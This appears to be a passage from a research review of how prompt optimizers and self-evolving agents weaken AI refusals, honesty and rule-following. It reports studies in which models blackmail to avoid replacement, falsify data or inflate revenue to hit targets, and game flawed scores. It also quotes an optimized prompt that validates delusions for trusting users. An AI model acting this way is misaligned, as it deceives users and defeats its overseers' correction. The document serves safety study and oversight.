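The effect is smaller on harmless tasks. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability, and counted how often the models wrongly refused ordinary work such as rating the politeness of a sentence. They used nine paraphrases of each prompt to separate the effect of the persona from that of the wording. Some personas increased false refusals in some models, but the effect was smaller in more capable models,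 and they conclude that earlier work had overestimated it.

A persona can also cancel the effect of tone. *Emotional Manipulation Through Prompt Engineering Amplifies Disinformation Generation* (2024) reports that OpenAI's models of the time produced disinformation less often when the request was rude, which agrees with the later finding that threats and guilt lower compliance. Rudeness made little difference when a persona described the model as a helpful supporter of the user's work. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced disinformation for 94 percent of rude requests with that persona and 28 percent without it. The persona result is more worrying for prompt optimization, because a line about being helpful and supportive looks harmless and a proposer might add it to any prompt.

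### Admitting that a question has no answer

Different wording affects honesty. Kumar (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, tested whether threats to a model's survival would make it scheme, and found a simpler failure. Eleven models from eight companies worked on 291 tasks, three times each per condition. Some tasks required the model to decline a multiple-choice question that had no answer. Others required it to ask for clarification or find the error in a draft solution.

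The study varied the system message and an instruction at the end of the task. The system message could be a threat (of shutdown or replacement, for example) or a harmless text of the same length. For the multiple-choice questions, the instruction told the model to pick a letter every time and never "claim insufficient information". For the draft solutions, it stated that the solution was correct. The study contains 67,221 scored responses, including those from further controls.

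The threat alone changed accuracy by less than 3 points in every model, compared with a neutral control. The instruction caused the drop in accuracy, as the table shows for six of the models. The figures are percentage points of overall accuracy lost, and the two columns come from separate runs.

| Model | Instruction with harmless message | Instruction with threat |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3 | 30.2 |
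| Grok 4.20 | 17.0 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9 | −0.2 |

Most of the loss for DeepSeek V4 Pro came from unanswerable questions. Under the threat and the instruction together, its success on them fell from 100 percent to 15.7 percent, because it picked a letter in the remaining cases. It still answered the answerable questions about as well as before.

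Kumar calls the instruction both necessary and sufficient for the collapse, but this understates the threat's effect. Adding the threat to the instruction roughly tripled the loss for DeepSeek V4 Pro and reduced it for Gemini and GPT-5.4. A threat that does nothing alone can therefore substantially strengthen or weaken an instruction's effect. Because optimizers write whole prompts, experiments that test one phrase at a time will miss such combinations.

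Whether this counts as dishonesty is debatable. A model that gives a letter when required to has followed instructions, and in the error-finding tasks it may have mistaken a false statement for a true one. But the reader gets a confident letter with no warning, so the model still fails in practice to meet the norm of expressing uncertainty. The study overstates the statistical significance of its results because it treats three attempts at one task as three independent tasks, but losses of 12 to 30 points on 291 tasks are too large to be explained by that error.

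The two Claude models' overall accuracy barely changed, but on the 33 tasks that called for a clarifying question, it fell by 14 points for Haiku and 20 for Sonnet when the prompt forbade asking. Kumar credits Anthropic's training for the overall resistance, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell sharply from nearly the same baseline as Sonnet's. The comparison suggests that capability isn't the cause, but it can't single out one training method because the two companies' models differ in many ways.

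This part of the evidence best supports the drift hypothesis, because optimizers already write the harmful kind of instruction. Melcer and colleagues' logic-puzzle prompt, for example, includes an order never to accept "unknown" prematurely. Customer-service prompts written by people contain similar lines.

Threats about accuracy may still damage honesty directly, as in Wang and Song's experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna. A model can respond to such a threat by guessing more, but it can't tell from a general threat of shutdown what to do differently.

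### Desperation inside the model

Researchers at Anthropic have looked for a mechanism that could connect emotional wording with misconduct. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, 1,200 stories for each. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its hidden states. If $\bar h_e$ is the average state over the stories about emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

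$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar h_k$$

that is, what distinguishes stories about this emotion from stories about emotions in general. They then removed the directions in which the model's states vary most on unemotional text. To test whether a vector affects behavior, they added it to the hidden states while the model worked, a method called steering:

$$h' = h + \alpha N \,\frac{v_e}{\lVert v_e \rVert}$$

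Here $N$ is the usual size of the hidden states at that layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this shows that the model feels anything.

In a test from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as a company's email assistant and learned that it faced replacement and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Steering the model with a "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with a "calm" vector lowered it. The vectors had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks whose requirements the model couldn't honestly meet. The released version rarely blackmails anyone in these tests.

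Steering a model toward desperation sometimes made it cheat more, even though its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Emotional wording in the output is therefore a poor guide to whether desperation is affecting the model's behavior.

There is some evidence that prompts can move a model's emotion vectors and that a desperate model cheats, but nobody tested whether a threat in a system prompt moves the "desperate" vector far enough to matter. The "afraid" vector rises as a user reports a larger and larger overdose of a painkiller, but the experiments on misconduct changed the hidden states directly. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text at hand and don't record a lasting mood, so the effect of an emergency at the top of a prompt might have faded by the time the model is adding up invoices. In the programming tasks,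 the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, so an impossible task may raise it more than emotional wording in the prompt does.

### Targets and broken rules

Several groups have tested agents whose target conflicts with a rule. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, built 40 such scenarios. In one, an agent that recruits patients for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. The model Minimax-M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and described this as correcting the data.

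Each scenario comes in two versions with the same files, tools and rules. One version commands the outcome ("We must ensure ..."), and the other only says that a good result would be valuable. Across the twelve models, the share of runs that broke the rules ranged from zero (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8 percent (Grok 4.20). Together, the models broke the rules in 159 of 474 runs (34 percent) with the command and 139 of 476 (29 percent) with the softer wording.

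The command therefore increased violations somewhat, but the choice of model mattered much more. In 50 matched pairs only the command led to a violation, and in 30 only the softer version did. Each version ran once, so some of those 80 differences may be due to chance. Both versions contain a target, so the comparison doesn't test what happens without one.

Context mattered far more than tone in two scenarios that required nearly the same work, checking whether experimental results met a statistical threshold. The models manipulated the data in 66.7 percent of runs when the agent was preparing a journal article, but in only 4.5 percent when it was preparing a grant renewal. The scenarios differ in more than one detail, so it's hard to say which made the difference.

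Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own runs, and the models rated 247 of the 298 violations as unethical, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of them.

*CoffeeBench* (2026), from Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, does include runs without a target. Six AI agents run competing and cooperating firms in a simulated coffee trade. When the agents' only goal was to maximize net income, no model the researchers evaluated engaged in misconduct. The researchers then gave two rival roasting firms a system prompt with a revenue target of $20,000, higher than any model had reached without a target, and a threat of replacement if they missed it. In all three runs with GPT-6 Astra in charge of both firms, the firms sold each other the same amount of coffee at about 60 times the market price and booked the sales as revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same target,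 turned down such an offer every time.

Besides making a threat, the prompt described every other measure as irrelevant and left the method entirely to the agent, which reads almost like permission. Any of these could have caused the inflated trades. Adding one sentence, either a warning about an outside audit or a statement that such trades are fraud, ended them in all three runs, and average revenue fell from $34,514 to about $17,300. Each version was run only three times, but the change from three out of three runs to none, with two different sentences, is hard to dismiss.

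Safety instructions can also strengthen refusals. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from the company's chat system prompt than with no system prompt. A search that shortens prompts could therefore weaken refusals by deleting such instructions, even if it adds nothing objectionable.

Stronger pressure doesn't always improve the score. In *EAIR* (2026), agents could pay compensation to a simulated customer, with a quarterly cap of $40. Stronger pressure to meet service targets, which combined harsher wording with warnings from a manager and consequences on a dashboard, raised the average payment from $62.83 to $71.96, further over the cap. The success rate stayed at 7.3 percent, so optimizing for success would not have favored the stronger version.

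A high score doesn't require misconduct either. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former supplier's prices. But GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs never caught lying, had the highest average balance, $15,515.

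The same model inflated its revenue in the coffee simulation. Opus 5.5 invented prices, but it considered colluding with competitors about thirty times and rejected it each time. A model's behavior on one norm evidently does not reliably predict its behavior on another, even when both concern honest business.

Agents sometimes break rules even when the prompt doesn't pressure them. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that longer tasks and unreliable tools were enough to make travel-planning agents violate users' explicit requirements more often. Researchers have to rule out such causes before attributing rule-breaking to a prompt's wording.

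### Why the norms respond differently

The most likely explanation is that the norms depend on different judgments. A model deciding whether to refuse has to assess what the request is for and who might be making it. An expert role or a routine setting suggests a legitimate purpose. A threat or a guilt trip suggests manipulation, which developers train models to recognize using many examples, and this would explain why coercion backfires on harmful requests.

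An unanswerable question contains nothing that would trigger a model's caution. An order to always pick a letter looks like an ordinary formatting rule, and training rewards models for following such rules. Kumar suggests that a survival threat may make Gemini more cautious and so partly protect it, which would explain its larger loss with the harmless message. The idea is untested, but it fits the refusal results.

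Rules and targets conflict only partway through the work, once honest methods have failed to meet the target. Until then, a prompt about targets may have no visible effect. When they conflict, the model has to weigh a number it can see against a rule it read many steps earlier, and a reminder such as the audit warning makes the rule prominent again.

These findings on refusals may not carry over to system prompts. The experiment with the clearest controls and the one with the widest range of framings both put the wording in the user's message, next to the harmful request. An optimizer usually writes the system prompt, which carries the developer's instructions, and models generally trust developers more than users. A threat there may therefore arouse less suspicion and lead to fewer refusals. *CoffeeBench* put its target and threat in the system prompt but didn't measure refusals.

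A developer who tests an optimized prompt against only one norm may miss violations of another. For example, a prompt with a threat and an order to always answer could pass a test of harmful requests, perhaps with more refusals than the seed prompt, and still lead the model to invent answers to questions that have none.

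## What optimizers write when the score rewards misconduct

An order never to answer "unknown" weakens honesty, and an optimizer is most likely to write such an order when doing so raises the score. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll deliberately ran GEPA on three tasks whose scores rewarded bad behavior, then read the winning prompts. Most of the prompts that frequently made the model misbehave also described the misbehavior in plain English.

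Their main interest was oversight. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train models, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the score has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it, and nobody can identify that strategy by looking at the numbers. Developers therefore look for signs of cheating in the reasoning the model writes before it answers. But a model doesn't have to write down a decision it can make without reasoning, and its reasoning on one task may reveal nothing about how it would handle a rare task. A prompt optimizer doesn't change the model's internal numbers, so anything the search learns must be in the prompt.

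### Three flawed scores

| Setting | What the model does | What the score rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading hints | Answers multiple-choice questions, half of which come with a hint toward a wrong answer | Following the hint if there is one, and answering correctly otherwise |
| Targeted sycophancy | Replies to a user with a false or speculative belief, after seeing notes on how that user treated earlier AI advice | Agreeing with trusting users and correcting skeptical ones |
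| Word chain | Links words into phrases, as in "rock and roll" and "roll the dice", then criticizes its own chain | Confident claims that the chain works |

A developer could accidentally introduce a flaw like the one in the word game. The grader is a language model that receives both the chain and the self-criticism, so disclosing a weak link gives it a reason to reject the chain.

Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA's prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning that exploited the scores about as often. In all three settings, a clear majority of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit, while it appeared less consistently in the trained models' reasoning. The comparison somewhat favors the prompts, because the researchers chose settings in which a model can cheat without reasoning about it. In programming tasks, where cheating usually takes planning, written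 reasoning tends to reveal it.

The difference was clearest for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The trained models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't believe a user's delusion, but they very rarely mentioned that they were treating users differently based on how trusting the users were.

### The prompt for skeptics and believers

One of GEPA's sycophancy prompts begins by calling for "Expert" performance and the maximum reward. The model must then use the notes on the user's history to classify the user as a "Skeptic", who checks facts or consults doctors and lawyers, or a "Believer", who follows AI advice "without review". It should "DEBUNK" the suspicion for a Skeptic and "VALIDATE" it for a Believer.

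The prompt includes sample replies to someone who thinks their tiles are tracking them. The reply for a skeptical user is that there is no scientific evidence for this and that a mental health professional could help. A believer, who is less likely to check the answer, gets a false one: tracking chips can be hidden in building materials, signal-blocking pouches may help, and the user is not being paranoid.

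This prompt relaxes honesty by plainly instructing the model to give one answer to one kind of user and the opposite answer to the other. It contains no threat, plea or fictional character, so a search for dramatic language would miss it. The nearest thing to a persona is "expert", which mostly means a style with heavy bold type, technical jargon and an air of authority.

Biddulph and Carroll also have a method for removing the parts of a prompt that don't raise the score. Here it removed the "Expert" opening and the rules about bold type, greetings and tone. It kept the rule for sorting users and the lists of what to tell each group, so for this prompt at least, the dishonest procedure raised the score and the removed parts added little or nothing.

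The result also weakens the rival hypothesis's claim that a proposer trained to be honest is unlikely to write sentences against honesty. GEPA's proposer wrote them in all three settings once the score rewarded them. It also kept instructions for good conduct where the score rewarded those. For example, the prompts often direct skeptical users to mental health professionals, because the score for those users required the reply to suggest talking to a human. When the feedback rewards harm, optimizers write prompts that lead models to set aside legal and ethical limits. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that manipulated feedback raised the success rate of harmful requests by up to 48 percentage points.

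### Deleting the offending lines

Because the strategy for exploiting the score is written in the prompt, a developer can remove it. Biddulph and Carroll call this prompt sanitization. A language model deletes the parts of the optimized prompt that describe the strategy, and the task model uses the rest. This generally lowered the flawed score, made exploitation less frequent, and improved performance on what the researchers actually wanted. Sanitization keeps the useful advice that optimized prompts usually also contain, such as how to find the right answer or structure a reply.

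In their example, sanitization removed the sorting rule and the replies for believers. Every user now gets the reply for skeptics, which mentions the lack of scientific evidence and suggests therapy. This is much safer, though it would badly serve a user whose suspicion was correct.

Sanitization sometimes left wording that still caused exploitation. In the setting with misleading hints, some hints were fake programs that appeared to grade the answers. The line "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" assigns a persona and doesn't mention hints or wrong answers, but it made the model copy the answer from such a program more often. In the sycophancy setting, a request for jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Leftover examples of bad replies could have the same effect as the deleted instructions. Exploitation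 was still less frequent than with the full prompt, and Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human reader could spot such lines.

An optimized prompt may not mention a bad habit that the model already has. In an early version of the word game, the instructions asked the model to judge its chain "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but it often wrote no criticism even before optimization, so GEPA didn't need to tell it to hide flaws. The researchers had to demand as many objections to each link as possible before the game could show what the score encouraged. A prompt that contains no bad instructions can therefore still produce misconduct, and a comparison with the seed prompt would miss it because the model behaves badly with both.

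In two of the three settings, no optimized prompt scored as high as the model trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words. Showing the proposer sample answers from a trained model narrowed the gap, even when that model's reasoning was left out. But a company that wants the highest score still has a reason to choose reinforcement learning, even though it can't read what the model learned as it could read a prompt.

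### Scores that went wrong by accident

Biddulph and Carroll deliberately built in their flaws, while Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes flaws that turned up over several months of optimizing prompts for commercial work, mostly reviewing contracts and legal compliance.

In an early prototype, the optimizer was improving the instructions for a model that rated code from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The model's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for everything. The human ratings were closer on average to 3 than to the mix of 4s and 5s the model had given before, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the optimizer kept the rewrite.

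Another case comes closer to norm drift. A loading error had reversed some of the human reviewers' decisions about which contract clauses broke the rules. A wrong label then led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules from the prompt, because a model that followed them gave answers that didn't match the label. The finished prompt would have been missing those rules, though nothing in it would have been objectionable.

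*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) also discusses a third case, in which the optimized prompt copied words that the grading model tended to reward in explanations. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. All this evidence is one engineer's account of systems they ran themselves, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases. It shows that such failures happen in practice, but not how often.

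Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured a similar effect in a controlled game. Each of two agents chooses from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying for a safety check, and it must also give up a small reward to post a warning. With the model Muse Spark 1.1, GEPA raised the share of games in which both agents chose correctly from 22.2 to 100 percent, while the rate at which agents paid for the safety check fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent over the same search.

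The prompt worked because the most attractive option in the game was always the unsafe one, so an agent could choose correctly without checking. Malenfant then kept the prompt fixed and changed the game. Success fell to 12.5 percent when the unsafe option no longer depended on how attractive the options were, and to zero when it was always the least attractive one. Skipping the check wasn't misconduct in the original game, where it saved effort and led to the correct choice. But a developer who looked only at success would have concluded that the agents had become safer, when they had stopped checking for danger.

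### Norms before and after ordinary work

The drift hypothesis is mostly about tasks whose scores don't reward misconduct, and very little direct evidence exists on those tasks. No published study seems to have compared several models' refusals and honesty under the seed and winning prompts from such a task. Han and Kim's experiment has the right design, but its rules came from the prompt. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists as an open problem whether a harness (the prompts, tools and code around a model) can improve itself without weakening safety.

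The closest evidence comes from agents that revise their own notes or procedures as they work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports two experiments with such agents. In one, a coding agent worked on real software bugs for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. In the other, an optimizer called AFlow spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps an agent follows to solve short programming problems. Neither task involved harmful requests. The researchers then measured how often each agent refused to write harmful code.

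*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with seven models. Agents did harmless tasks on websites or in simulated households and saved short notes on how they did them. With each new request, the agent then received the three most relevant notes. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

| What the agent learned | Model | Measure | Before | After |
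|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies from fixing bugs | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 |
| Steps for programming problems | Qwen2.5-72B | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 |
| Notes from web tasks | GPT-4o | Harmful browser tasks carried out | 37.0 | 50.0 |
| Notes from web tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harmful browser tasks carried out | 17.0 | 23.0 |
| Notes from household tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harmful household tasks carried out | 30.1 | 39.0 |

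In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the rate of harmful behavior rose for all seven models on all three safety tests. GPT-4o originally carried out 37 percent of the harmful browser tasks, and this rose to 51 percent with notes saved during continuous use. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra description of the same length, the rate was 38 percent, so longer prompts alone didn't cause the rise.

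The likely cause is that the notes describe how to complete tasks but never when to stop. Zhao and colleagues read cases where notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the notes contained either generic steps, such as opening something and placing an object inside, or steps that are harmless in most settings but dangerous in some, such as lighting a fire. Retrieving more notes made the agent less safe, even though each note was harmless. When the agent's experience also included refusals, it behaved more safely but began to refuse harmless requests.

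This is the best evidence that drift can occur without a score that rewards misconduct, but it may not fully apply to optimized prompts. An agent with a memory looks up notes that resemble the current request, so it reads a harmful request alongside instructions for doing something similar. A fixed prompt for reading invoices would not supply such instructions. But the long lists of task rules that GEPA writes look a lot like these notes, and both are almost entirely about getting the task done. An obvious next step would be to run the same safety tests on GEPA's prompts.

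The drop in the AFlow experiment has a more mechanical explanation. The optimized procedure generates three answers and then has a model combine them or choose among them, and that last step tended to favor the most detailed answer. A refusal is seldom the most detailed. If the agent refuses 36.3 percent of the time on each independent attempt, the chance that all three attempts are refusals is

$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

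or 4.8 percent, close to the measured 5.6. The real attempts can't have been independent, since some requests are easier to refuse than others and the model ran with little randomness. Still, the calculation shows that a procedure for picking the best answer can remove most refusals without any sentence that discourages them.

Simple reminders restored only some of the lost refusals. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent. Adding a line about safety to the step that combines answers raised the refusal rate from 5.6 to 13.1 percent.

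Customer feedback can create a flawed score after an agent is in use. In a simulation from the same paper, a customer-service agent behaved acceptably for about 50 rounds, so a test at launch would have found nothing wrong. The agent then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that usefulness and harm can rise together. The study tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving reusable procedures, all with the same underlying model. Learning raised the completion of harmless tasks in 15 combinations and of harmful tasks in 17. Ranking the methods by usefulness alone would hide the increase in harm. But half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, so the experiment is closer to a poisoning attack than to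 ordinary optimization.

### Evidence in the other direction

When safety is part of the score, optimizers can improve it. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) searched for protective harnesses for 15 combinations of model and field of work. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 50.9 to 12.6 percent, while usefulness fell by 3.3 points. In *SecureForge* (2026), GEPA reduced security weaknesses in generated code significantly more than MIPRO did.

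*Optimizing LLM Prompt Engineering with DSPy Based Declarative Learning* (2026) reports that DSPy lowered GPT-4-Turbo's rate of made-up facts by about 25 to 30 percent. But the system also checked statements against retrieved documents, so the wording of the prompts may have contributed little to the improvement.

A search for safety can also have mixed results. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tested a harness that had evolved from a hand-written one. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the harness cut the success rate of prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads) from 18 to 10 percent, but the success rate of harmful requests rose from zero to 3.3 percent. One line in the harness was an instruction not to refuse automation requests over "copyright/TOS/spam or reputational concerns". It might reduce needless refusals, but it also loosens limits on the agent in a prompt meant to make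 it safer. The experiment doesn't isolate the line's effect, and the 3.3-point rise is small.

Tests of drift also need to compare the same agent before and after the search, because putting a model inside an agent can change its behavior without any optimization. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that a harness called DrugAgent raised compliance with direct harmful requests by 70 percentage points in one case, to 72 percent, while some other harnesses left compliance unchanged or lowered it.

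### What a human reviewer can catch

Biddulph and Carroll make a good case for human review. A search produces one prompt, which someone can read before anyone uses it, whereas written reasoning has to be monitored task by task. Hardly anyone who read the sycophancy prompt would approve it. Such a prompt also reveals the flaw in the score, so a developer can fix it before using the score to train a model.

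The case is weaker for changes that don't look wrong. Wahi points out that people can read an optimized prompt and still fail to foresee what a small edit will do. Few reviewers would object to a "logic engine" or to a step that combines three answers. They would notice the deleted compliance rules only if they compared the new prompt with the old one line by line.

Some bad rules also look like ordinary advice. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark about financial documents in which 95.2 percent of the lines that state a unit, such as millions, come directly before a table. An optimizer could tell the model to look there for units, which sounds sensible but depends on how those documents are laid out. Held-out questions use the same documents, so they wouldn't expose the problem. On programming tasks, one optimized harness's gain fell from 8.57 to 3.81 points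 when only the formatting of the task descriptions and the order of the fields in tool output changed.

Agents that keep revising themselves are even harder to review, because they never have a final version to read. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that such an agent may remove safety restrictions written into its own harness. It recommends keeping safeguards in parts the agent can't edit and reviewing the evolved code before use. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, finds little evidence on whether repairs last once an agent starts learning again.

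Automatic checks can catch some of what readers miss. In Wahi's current system, fixed rules can reject a new prompt even if a language model has approved it. The test sets also include cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers to rerun a full set of tests on every behavior they care about before deploying a changed prompt. Even a small set can catch a large change. Running fifty harmful requests before and after AFlow's search would very probably have revealed that refusals had fallen from about 36 percent to 6 percent, which someone reading the new procedure had little reason to suspect.
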